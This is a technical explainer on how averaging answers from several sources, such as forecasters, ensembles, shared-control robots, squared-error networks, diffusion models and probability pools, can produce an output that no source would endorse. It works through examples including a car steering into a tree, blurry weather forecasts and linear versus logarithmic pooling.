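# Averaging Incompatible Answers: When Combining Models Produces an Output None of Them Would Endorse

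## What does averaging promise, and when does it land where no source stands?

Aggregation means combining several answers to one question into a single answer. Forecasters average their predictions, electorates count votes, and AI developers merge the outputs of several models, or the judgments of many people, into one number or text. This usually improves accuracy, but it can also produce an answer that every contributor would reject. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (Baliesnyi, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2023) describes an example from self-driving cars: if human drivers safely passed a tree in their path equally often on the left and on the right, a model that learns a single steering angle from their recordings will average the two and drive into the tree.

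A source is anything that contributes an answer, such as a forecaster, a judge, a human rater, or a model. Several answers from the same model also count as separate sources. An aggregation rule turns the sources' answers into one output. For numbers and probabilities, the rule is usually a mean or a median. The same is often true for actions. For example, some robots execute a weighted average of the operator's command and the onboard computer's. For votes, the rule is a count. For text, a language model can read several drafts and write a new one from them.

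Companies that train language models ask people which of two responses they prefer, and use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The comparisons may come from thousands of people with different tastes, but the reward model combines their preferences into one score.

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, together with a rule for combining their outputs. A single language model can also produce several answers to combine. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it picks each piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers call each answer a sample and often combine many of them.

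### Acceptable answers

A source endorses an answer if it would accept that answer by its own stated beliefs or standards. Each source has a set of acceptable answers, which usually includes more than the one it gives. For example, a driver who steers 10 degrees left would probably accept 8 or 12. Sources are incompatible when their sets have no answer in common. An output is an unendorsed compromise when no source would accept it.

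These two conditions often occur together, but they are different. Suppose a driver must steer at least 5 degrees left or right to miss a tree. If one driver insists on the left and the other on the right, their sets of acceptable angles don't overlap, and the average of 0 degrees is in neither. But most drivers would accept either side. Their sets are then identical, so the drivers are compatible, yet averaging a left turn with an equal right turn still hits the tree. Sources can also be incompatible and have an average that one of them accepts. Suppose three friends want dinner between 6 and 7, between 7 and 8, and between 9 and 10. No time suits all of them, but if each proposes the midpoint of their range, the mean is 7:50, which suits the second friend but not the other two.

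### One truth with noise, or two accounts of the world

The best-known case for averaging comes from the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. According to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he had 787 guesses and thought that the sixpenny fee and the hope of a prize had deterred jokers, leaving mostly butchers and farmers who knew the business. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8 percent. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess was exactly right.

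It was partly luck that the mean was exactly right, but it is less surprising that it came close, because each guess was the same ox's weight plus a personal error. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the mean of N guesses has variance σ²/N. With 787 guessers, the typical error shrinks by a factor of about 28. The guessers also have little reason to reject the result, since a butcher who said 1,150 would hardly call 1,200 absurd.

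Now suppose half the crowd had misread the card and guessed the weight of the living animal, about 2,000 pounds. The mean would be around 1,600, a poor answer to either question, and adding more guessers would only make that mean more precise. Noise is error around a common value, but these two groups are incompatible because they are estimating different quantities. We can't always tell from the guesses alone which kind of disagreement is present.

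Shared error is a separate problem, and a large one for language models. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave models Fermi problems, which call for rough order-of-magnitude estimates, and averaged up to 30 samples from the same model. They averaged logarithms, which is sensible when answers span many powers of ten. The expected squared error of such an average is b² + σ²/N, where b is the model's bias on that question, σ² is the variance of its samples around that biased value, and N is the number of samples. Only the σ²/N term shrinks as N grows. In ten open-weight models, bias made up about 87 percent of the squared error, so even unlimited samples could remove only about 13 percent. In practice, averaging lowered the typical error by about 6 percent.

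### What the squared-error identity guarantees

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, put the benefit of averaging into one equation. Score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth. Then

error of the mean = average error of the members − spread of the members,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members from their own mean. The proof takes a few lines. Call the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their mean m and the truth y, and split each error into two parts, xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y). Squaring gives (xᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y). Average this over the members, and the last term vanishes, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What remains is: average error = spread + error of the mean. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the same algebra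 for weighted averages, where it works just as well so long as the weights add up to one.

Suppose two forecasts are 0 and 10, and the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 100 and 0, which average 50. The mean forecast is 5, and each forecast lies 5 away from it, so the spread (the average squared distance from the mean) is 25. The mean forecast's squared error is also 25, which equals the average squared error minus the spread (50 − 25).

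A spread can't be negative, so the mean never does worse than the average member, and it does strictly better whenever the members disagree. The proof doesn't require the members to be independent or unbiased. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that the spread doesn't depend on the truth, so anyone can compute it before the answer is known. For the same reason, it can't distinguish noise from incompatibility. Answers of 0 and 10 have a spread of 25 whatever the truth is. If the truth is 5, both are bad readings of it and their mean is exactly right. If the truth is 10, one source was right and the other was badly wrong.

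The guarantee also compares the mean only with the average member, and the best member may be much better than the mean. In the example, the source that gave 10 was exactly right, and averaging made the answer worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining models sometimes beat the best member and sometimes didn't. On Fermi problems, five models from different developers had a mean error of 1.95 orders of magnitude individually and 1.45 once averaged, while the best of the five had an error of 1.80. On mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, where the models were combined by majority vote, the best team of five scored 83.2 percent. That was 22 points above its average member but below its strongest, which scored 86.8 percent alone.

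Although the spread appears with a minus sign, more disagreement helps only if it comes without extra individual error. If the forecast of 0 changes to −10 and the truth stays at 10, the spread rises from 25 to 100, but the average error rises from 50 to 200, so the squared error of the mean rises from 25 to 100. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, accordingly treat diversity as one side of a trade-off to manage.

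When models are about equally accurate, diversity does determine which team forecasts best. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five language models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, then tried every permitted way of dividing five samples among them. The best team never consisted of one model repeated. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, though only the third most accurate alone, because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50 percent forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since either could substitute for the other. The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores, because there were so few questions and the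 winning team was picked on the same questions used to score it.

A similar guarantee holds for other convex losses. A loss is convex when its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. For every such loss, the loss at the mean is at most the mean of the losses, a result called Jensen's inequality. Absolute error is convex, and so is the logarithmic score common in probability forecasting. Wood and colleagues sharpen the inequality into an exact equation, with its own spread term, for a large family of losses called Bregman divergences. The equation requires a combining rule matched to the loss. Squared error requires the ordinary mean, and the logarithmic score requires a normalised geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n probabilities for each outcome, rescaled so that the results sum to one. Aitchison and colleagues scored an ordinary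 mean logarithmically, so the inequality applies to their ensemble but that exact equation does not.

Wood and colleagues also complain that people often wrongly cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result as the reason all ensembles work. Their result covers only one loss with one combining rule. Outside the convex family, a combination can do worse than its average member.

### A score that ignores near misses

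Suppose the forecasts are still 0 and 10, and the truth is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. If an answer counts as right when it is within 2 of the truth, each source is right half the time, but their mean of 5 is never right.

The same 5 does well under squared error. Each source has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an expected error of 50. The mean always scores 25, and no other fixed number does better. Squared error rewards an answer for being closer even when it is wrong, whereas a threshold score gives no credit for a smaller miss that still falls outside the threshold. A threshold suits a driver choosing which side of a tree to pass, because steering down the middle means hitting it. Which score fits depends on what the answer is for, and for some purposes a number in the middle is what one wants.

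The "within 2" score assigns a loss of 0 to a hit and 1 to a miss. If the truth is 10, the members' losses are 1 and 0, which average one half, but the mean's loss is 1. Jensen's inequality fails here because the loss is not convex. Wood and colleagues prove a stronger result for scores that count only right and wrong. Under any combining rule, the gain or loss from combining depends on the true answer, so it can't be calculated from the forecasts alone, whereas with squared error it can.

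The Fermi experiment has its own threshold score, which counts an estimate as right if it is within a factor of ten of the reference answer. A single sample was right on 31.6 percent of the questions, the average of 30 samples on 33.4 percent, and at least one of the 30 on 57.3 percent. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are implausible, but the pattern held without the suspect items, with the average right on 43.6 percent and at least one sample right on 70.8 percent. The gap is an upper limit on what picking a single answer could recover, since reaching it would require always knowing which sample is right. Averaging still did slightly better than a single sample, even under a threshold. Samples from one model mostly cluster around a single value, so their average seldom falls into a gap between rival answers.

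### Closure

The tree and the two forecasts have the same structure. A set is closed under an aggregation rule if applying the rule to its members always gives a member of the set. For weighted means, the closed sets are the convex ones, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The numbers from 8 to 12 form a convex set, but adding the numbers from −2 to 2 makes the set non-convex, because 5 lies between the two groups and belongs to neither.

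The pooled set contains every answer that at least one source accepts. If this set is closed under the rule and every source accepts its own answer, the output always has at least one endorser. Without closure, an endorser is not guaranteed, though the output may still have one. For example, if the driver who steers 10 degrees left gets 90 percent of the weight and the other steers 10 degrees right, the car goes 8 degrees left and clears the tree.

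Engineers build machines that average the commands of two drivers. In shared control, a person and a computer steer together. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot whose velocity is half the operator's joypad command and half the command of its obstacle-avoidance software, with the weight of 0.5 chosen by rule of thumb. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, call this kind of linear blending one of the most widely used methods in the field. They warn that blending two commands, each safe alone, can cause a collision, because the free space around obstacles isn't convex.

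Their own system for a robot arm still blends the two commands but adds two protections. The computer's weight falls as the commands diverge, so the operator has most of the control in a strong conflict. A filter then adjusts the arm's joints to keep it clear of obstacles. In simulation and in a virtual-reality trial with ten participants, the filter cut the time the arm spent too close to obstacles. However, the filter acts after the averaging. If two equally weighted commands pointed to opposite sides of a post, their average would not show which side either source had chosen.

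Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, worked out when blending is the right choice. The paper treats the operator's intention and the computer's plan as two probability distributions over paths. If each is a bell curve with a single peak, the path that best reconciles them is a weighted average, as in the noise case. If either has several peaks, blending is generally no longer the best choice, and an obstacle with a way round on each side produces two peaks. If the computer's plan favors one side while the operator heads safely for the other, equal weights steer between the two routes. A heavy weight on the computer overrides the operator's good decision, and a heavy weight on the operator leaves the operator without help. Trautman's alternative retains the computer's second-best route and takes it because it lies close to the operator's. The analysis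 is theoretical and was not tested in experiments.

Sometimes no halfway answer exists. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of an operator who commands "up" while the computer commands "right", and no third command represents a mixture of the two. The paper proposes that both sources give probabilities over commands, which are then averaged. The result might be an even chance of "up" and "right", so the robot would draw a command that one of the sources had proposed.

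So closure depends partly on what one averages. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It represents each policy by how often the policy leads to each situation and takes each action there. Expected cost is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the policies that stay under a cost limit form a convex set, and any average of them stays under the limit too. To carry out a mixture of two policies, the algorithm picks one at random before an episode begins and follows it to the end. An equal mixture of the two drivers' policies would pass the tree on the left on half the trips and on the right on the other half, rather than steering into it. A limit on expected cost still doesn't guarantee that no single trip goes wrong.

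The problem may not arise often on real roads. Baliesnyi and colleagues tested several steering models on a narrow rally track in Estonia, including some designed to represent more than one good option. The plain model, which outputs a single angle, needed the fewest interventions from the safety driver, averaging 1.66 per run against 2.33 to 4.66 for the others. Three runs per model are too few to rank them reliably, but the more flexible models clearly didn't do better. The researchers think this is because following a road seldom offers two good choices. They had seen the averaging error cause slight swerves towards side roads at junctions, but the swerves stayed small because the human drivers had rarely turned off.

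## Why do models trained to minimise error produce outputs between the real possibilities?

The steering model averages left and right because it is trained only to reduce its squared error on the recordings, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average.

To see why, hold the input fixed, such as one view of the road from the car's camera. Suppose the targets that go with this input have mean μ and variance v. If the model predicts c, its expected squared error is

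E(t − c)² = v + (μ − c)².

This is the same algebra as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, with possible targets in place of forecasts. The model can't change v, so its best output is c = μ. Statisticians call μ the conditional mean, because it is the mean of the targets given that input.

If a target is −1 or +1 with equal chance, predicting its mean, 0, always gives a squared error of 1. Predicting +1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Training to minimise squared error therefore moves the model's prediction towards 0, a value that never occurs. Training to minimise absolute error doesn't have this effect, because every prediction from −1 to +1 has an average absolute error of 1. If the probability of +1 rises to 51 percent, the best prediction is +1 under absolute error but 0.02 under squared error.

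### A robot arm with two solutions

More data and bigger networks don't remove the problem, because, as *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) proved, a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data converges exactly on the conditional mean. The paper's main example is a simulated robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. The joint angles determine where the hand goes, but a robot has to calculate the angles from the desired position. Many positions have two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down.

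Bishop trained an ordinary network on 1,000 random poses by minimising squared error, then tested it on 1,000 more. Wherever both solutions existed, the two elbow angles averaged to 180 degrees, a straight arm, so the hand overshot to the outer edge of its reach. Over the whole test set, the typical (root-mean-square) positioning error was 0.0578, nearly 6 percent of the arm's full length.

A mixture density network describes the whole range of targets instead of one value. For each input, it outputs the centre, width and weight of several bell curves. Training raises the probability that the weighted sum of these curves assigns to the observed targets. To get a single answer, the robot can use the centre of the curve with the largest weight. With two curves, the positioning error fell to 0.0053.

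Bishop also pointed out that the conditional mean is sometimes what one wants. If the targets are labels coded as 0 or 1, their mean is the probability of a 1. Language models likewise output probabilities for the next piece of text, so they never have to blend two words.

### Blurred video

Averaging makes predicted images blurry. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) explains why early video predictors had this fault. If a pixel is equally likely to take either of two values, the value halfway between them minimises the expected squared error. Across a whole frame, a ball that might roll left or right becomes two faint balls.

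Researchers trained networks to predict the next frame of a sports video from the previous four. They tested the networks on 378 clips from another collection and scored only the parts of the image that moved. One alternative to squared error added a penalty for getting the edges between neighbouring pixels wrong. Another added adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish real frames from predicted ones and the predictor learns to produce frames that the second network classifies as real. This discourages the predictor from averaging two possible futures, because the second network can easily identify the average as fake.

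The plain squared-error network scored 27.6 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the real frame, where higher is better. Copying the last frame scored 28.6. The network that combined both additions reached 31.5 and was also sharper. The similarity measure is calculated from squared error, so an ideal squared-error network should have been hard to beat on it. The plain network's poor score suggests that it had learned badly, in addition to producing blur. The comparison is also imperfect because the best networks had extra training on larger image patches.

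### From one blurred forecast to many sharp ones

The first successful AI weather models had the same fault. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) trained a network with squared error on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. The network uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then repeats this step to forecast ten days. It beat the leading single physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. But its maps grew smoother at longer lead times, so that a storm that might arrive in either of two places turns into a weak disturbance spread over both.

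Blurring a forecast can lower its squared error, so GraphCast might have scored better only because its forecasts were blurrier. Lam and colleagues checked this by blurring each system's forecasts with the filter that most reduced their error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88 percent of the targets, so most of its advantage did not come from blurring.

GraphCast's successor, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), predicts whole weather states that could occur. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a weather map. Different starting noise gives a different forecast. Single GenCast forecasts stay sharp even 15 days ahead, while the mean of 50 of them is blurry and looks much like GraphCast's output.

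Averages also distort quantities that forecasters calculate from them. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 metres per second, either due east or due west with equal chance. The average wind vector is zero, which implies calm weather, even though the wind is certain to blow at 10 metres per second. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast greatly underestimated wind speeds for this kind of reason, while GenCast had almost no such bias.

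Developers need a different score to reward a spread of forecasts, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It takes the average distance between the forecasts and the truth, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. If the truth is −1 or +1 with equal chance, a model that always predicts 0 scores 1 on average, as does a model that always predicts +1. A model that predicts −1 half the time and +1 the other half is also 1 away from the truth on average, but its forecasts are on average 1 away from each other, so the subtraction lowers its score to 0.5 and rewards it for representing both possibilities.

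On this score, GenCast beat ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets. Price and colleagues also made an ensemble by running GraphCast from many slightly different starting conditions, but it beat ENS on only 27 percent. This approach performs poorly because smoothing makes the ensemble's members too similar and its forecast overconfident, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

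In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) then trained a model, FGN, directly on CRPS. It beat GenCast on 99.9 percent of targets, by 6.5 percent on average, and its forecasts stayed sharp for 15 days. However, its training scores each location separately, so a model trained this way could give every town the right chance of rain and still produce maps containing half a storm. FGN mostly avoids this problem, and the researchers suspect that is because its randomness comes from just 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe. Some of its maps still contain faint honeycomb patterns.

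These methods are now in everyday use. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). Its first version was also trained on a form of CRPS. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the ensemble's members lack the smoothing of AIFS Single, which makes one forecast and is trained on squared error (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026 and still runs them side by side.

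Sampling no longer requires much computing either. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, trained three small networks in 2.7 days on a single graphics processor, and together they beat ENS on 96 percent of 570 targets. FGN, which used far more computing, was still about 6 percent better. An average leaves out the range of possible outcomes, as Cheon's forecast of the July 2022 heatwave shows. Five days ahead, the ensemble's mean put England and northern France 7.7 degrees above normal. The actual figure was 9.35, well inside the members' range of 4.1 to 12.1.

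### Robots that copy people

Robots that learn from human demonstrations have the same problem as the steering model. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi et al., 2023) used a diffusion model to generate a short sequence of movements at a time. In one task, a robot pushing a T-shaped block could go around it on either side. The system went left on some attempts and right on others, without switching sides during an attempt. Two earlier methods strongly favoured one side, and another had trouble sticking to either. Across four sets of robot tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9 percent. Later systems, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024), generate movements with a closely related technique called flow matching.

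*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan et al., 2025) found that flow-based models succeed on common benchmarks because they refine the action in stages, with some noise added during training, and not because they can represent several good options. A simple two-step model trained by regression performed about as well. This is consistent with the Estonian driving test. Averaging across options does cause failures, but avoiding it can't help much on a benchmark whose tasks seldom offer two equally good actions.

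### Covering every peak or choosing one

A peak in a probability distribution is called a mode, and a distribution with several modes is multimodal. When a model is too simple to represent all the modes, the measure of fit determines whether the model spreads across them or concentrates on one.

The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. If p is the real distribution and q is the model's, KL(p‖q) is large when the model gives little probability to something that often happens, while KL(q‖p) is large when the model often produces something that almost never happens.

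Suppose we fit a single bell curve q to p, an equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1), where N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Minimising KL(p‖q) makes q match the mean and variance of p, which gives N(0, 26). The variance of 26 is the sum of each peak's own variance, 1, and its squared distance from the mean, 25. Minimising KL(q‖p) instead gives a curve very close to either N(−5, 1) or N(5, 1).

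| Fitted curve | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 26) | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| N(5, 1) | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve is highest at 0, where p is almost zero. About 30 percent of its samples fall between −2 and 2, compared with about 0.1 percent of the samples from p. The narrow curve produces realistic values but misses half of them because it leaves out an entire peak. Its KL(q‖p) is still only log 2, or about 0.69.

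Most training raises the probability the model assigns to the training data, which amounts to minimising KL(p‖q). Bishop showed that squared error is the special case where the model is a single bell curve of fixed width. Minimising KL(p‖q) rather than KL(q‖p) isn't enough to cause averaging, because a model with two bell curves could match p exactly, and then both divergences would be zero.

Dropping possibilities is called mode collapse, and it is a well-known problem in generative adversarial networks. These train two networks against each other, the method Mathieu and colleagues used to sharpen video. The generator can produce a few images that the other network classifies as real and never produce the rest. The video predictor had a related limit. It received no random input, so it always gave the same output for a given clip and could at best show one plausible future. Training on human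 preferences can also narrow the range of a language model's answers.

Mode averaging and mode collapse therefore need different checks. A single example can reveal averaging, because the averaged output is itself wrong. A collapsed model may produce only good examples, so finding the fault requires comparing many outputs with the full range of real ones. If the modes are the answers of different sources, averaging gives an answer that perhaps nobody accepts, while collapse gives one source's answer and omits the others.

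### How diffusion models land in the gap

Diffusion models produce sharp outputs even though they also train on squared error. Developers add random noise to real examples and train the network to predict the noise. This is equivalent to predicting the original example, and the best prediction is again a conditional mean.

The −1 or +1 target shows why this normally works. Adding noise with standard deviation σ gives a noisy value x, and the best estimate of the original is tanh(x/σ²), an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. With heavy noise (σ = 3), x = 0.5 gives an estimate of about 0.06, nearly the average of the two possibilities. With light noise (σ = 0.3), the same x gives almost exactly 1. Generation starts with heavy noise and removes it gradually, moving only part of the way towards the current estimate at each step. The early averages don't normally end up in the output because the value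 drifts towards one side before the noise is gone.

As the noise disappears, the S-curve steepens until the correct estimate jumps from −1 to +1 as x crosses 0. Neural networks have trouble learning sudden jumps and tend to replace them with a slope. A sample that falls on this slope near the end of denoising can get an estimate such as 0.2 and stay there.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) identified this failure in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* and named it mode interpolation. They describe it using the score function, which gives the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. In the example, the score is the best estimate minus x, divided by σ², so it changes steeply in the same place as the best estimate.

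Their simplest test used a mixture of three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between two neighbouring peaks is ten standard deviations from either centre. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 values from this mixture and generated 100 million samples. Some landed in the gaps between peaks, where there was no training data. More training data or more denoising steps reduced the number. Moving the third peak from 3 to 4 made samples in the wider gap much rarer. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 peaks, the stray samples fell only between nearest neighbours.

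The most convincing part of the experiment was a control in which the researchers replaced the network's learned score function with the correct one and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. This produced no stray samples, so the learned score function was the cause, at least in this simple setting.

The next experiments used images. In one dataset, each picture had three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no shape appeared twice. A model trained on these pictures repeated a shape in about 5 percent of the pictures it generated. Another model, trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, produced hands with missing or extra fingers.

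The evidence is weaker for the pictures with two squares and for the hands. Aithal and colleagues define mode interpolation as a blend of two real examples in the space of the data, but a picture with two squares isn't a pixel-by-pixel blend of two pictures with one. They argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation, where the two-square pictures lay between two groups of ordinary ones. But they saw this in a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space, and such projections can distort distances. For the hands, they rely mainly on the analogy with the shapes.

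The same mechanism suggests a way to detect bad samples. The network's estimate of the finished output should settle near the end of generation, but it keeps changing for a sample stuck between modes, so the researchers measured its variance over the late steps. In the three-peak test, a threshold on this variance removed 95 percent of the stray samples and kept 98 percent of the good ones. For the shapes, both figures were 95 percent. For about 130 images of hands that the researchers labelled themselves, the threshold removed 80 percent of the bad samples and kept 81 percent of the good ones.

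Filtering matters more when a model trains on its own output. Using the grid of 25 peaks, the researchers trained each new model on samples from the previous one. The stray samples between the peaks multiplied, and by the twentieth generation the peaks had almost merged into one. Removing high-variance samples before each round slowed the merging.

Later work mostly supports the link with smoothing. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a correction that restores sharpness between modes. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that smoother scores were associated with more hallucinations in experiments on image datasets, and also proposes a correction.

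However, a model with no smoothing would copy its training set instead of producing anything new. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that when training examples are spaced evenly along a line, a smoothed score makes the model generate new points between them. These points are valid if the real data fill the line, and are errors only where the real data also have a gap.

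There is another explanation for the extra fingers. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes such mistakes to networks that work on small patches of an image. Each patch looks like part of a real hand, but nothing ensures that the whole hand has five fingers. Both explanations could be true, and the hand experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

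### Averaging the networks themselves

Developers sometimes average two networks' weights, the numbers that control the strength of each connection, instead of their outputs. They take two networks with the same layout and set each weight in the combined network to the mean of the two corresponding weights.

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce wrong answers even when the networks agree on every input. Network A has one input, x, and two hidden units, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs, so it computes |x|, the size of x without its sign. Network B is identical except that its first unit receives −x and its second receives x, so it also computes |x|. Averaging their weights makes both units receive 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every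 input. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead would still give |x|.

The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so networks trained separately can store similar skills in different places. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights but showed them the data in different orders. They then measured error along the straight path between the two sets of trained weights. For larger networks, error rose sharply along this path if the pair split at the very start of training, but the rise mostly disappeared if they split after a short period of shared training.

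This is why averaging weights often works for versions of one pretrained model. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averaged several fine-tuned versions of a large image classifier and reached 90.94 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. For networks trained separately, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022) first reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other's. On a small-image benchmark, the equal average of two sufficiently wide networks then performed about as well as the originals, but narrower networks still lost accuracy when averaged.

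## What happens when conflicting probability forecasts are combined?

A forecast that gives a probability for every possible value can leave two possibilities open, which a single number can't do. Whether the combined forecast still leaves both open depends on the aggregation rule. The three common rules all take weighted averages, but of different things.

The linear pool averages the probabilities themselves. Suppose source i has weight wᵢ, the weights add up to one, and the source gives the value x a probability of pᵢ(x). (For a continuous quantity, pᵢ(x) is a probability density.) The pooled probability is

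p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x).

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean, which amounts to averaging logarithms, and then multiplies by a constant c so that the total is one:

p(x) = c · p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ.

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with two weather forecasts. One expert's probabilities for sun, cloud and rain are 60, 36 and 4 percent, and the other's are 75, 5 and 20. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives 75, 15 and 10 percent, and the linear pool gives 67.5, 20.5 and 12.

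Quantile averaging applies only to numerical quantities. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50 percent quantile. If Qᵢ(u) is source i's quantile for the share u, the combined forecast has the quantiles

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u).

### Two peaks or one

Suppose two equally weighted sources forecast N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1). Their linear pool is the two-peaked mixture from the previous section, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. The pool, like each source, gives a probability of only about 0.003 percent to values between −1 and 1, but anyone who saw only the mean and standard deviation would think 0 was a typical value.

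The logarithmic pool is very different. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a bell curve with mean m and variance 1 is −(x − m)²/2. Averaging the two logarithms therefore averages two squared distances:

½ · (x + 5)²/2 + ½ · (x − 5)²/2 = x²/2 + 12.5.

Rescaling removes the constant 12.5, and the remaining term, x²/2, is that of N(0, 1). The pool is therefore N(0, 1), which gives values between −1 and 1 a probability of 68 percent. Averaging squared distances leads to the midpoint here for the same reason it led the steering model into the tree.

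Quantile averaging gives N(0, 1) too. The sources' 90 percent quantiles are −3.72 and 6.28, whose average is 1.28, the 90 percent quantile of N(0, 1). The other quantiles work the same way. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that the rule preserves the shape of the forecasts if they differ only in location and scale.

N(0, 1) is an unendorsed compromise, because 0 is five standard deviations from each source's mean. It is also as narrow as either source's forecast, so the disagreement between them is visible only in the rescaling constant, c. The area under the logarithmic pool's curve was about 0.000004 before rescaling, so c had to be about 270,000, whereas it would have been 1 if the sources had agreed.

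None of the sources would endorse the linear pool either, since a source that forecasts a value near 5 would not give an even chance to one near −5. But any value that is likely under the pool is also likely under at least one source.

Logarithmic pools tend to have one peak. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, as with a bell curve, and every log-concave density has a single peak. An average of concave functions is concave, so the logarithmic pool of log-concave forecasts is also log-concave. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) counts this as an advantage and proposes logarithmic pooling for probability distributions that language models write. One of its tests involves two agents with weak, opposite suspicions about a coin. Each agent's belief is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, roughly what one would believe after seeing *a* heads and *b* tails, and the logarithmic pool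 averages the agents' values of *a* and of *b*.

That is sensible for weak opposing suspicions, which should cancel. But suppose one source's forecast is Beta(80, 20), with a mean of about 80 percent heads, and the other's is Beta(20, 80). Their pool is Beta(50, 50), which is concentrated around a fair coin, a possibility to which both sources assign almost no probability.

The result also depends on how much probability each source gives to values near the other's. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. If the sources report Cauchy distributions centred on −5 and 5, each with a scale of 1, their logarithmic pool keeps two peaks, and its density at 0 is about 40 percent of its height at the peaks. The pool's shape can therefore depend on tail probabilities that may have been set with little thought.

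Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that the combining rule matched to a score has the largest guaranteed improvement over a source picked at random. For the logarithmic score, that rule is the logarithmic pool. The table applies the logarithmic score to the two bell curves, written as a loss, so lower is better.

| True value | Average of the sources | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
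|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or −5 | 25.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.9 |

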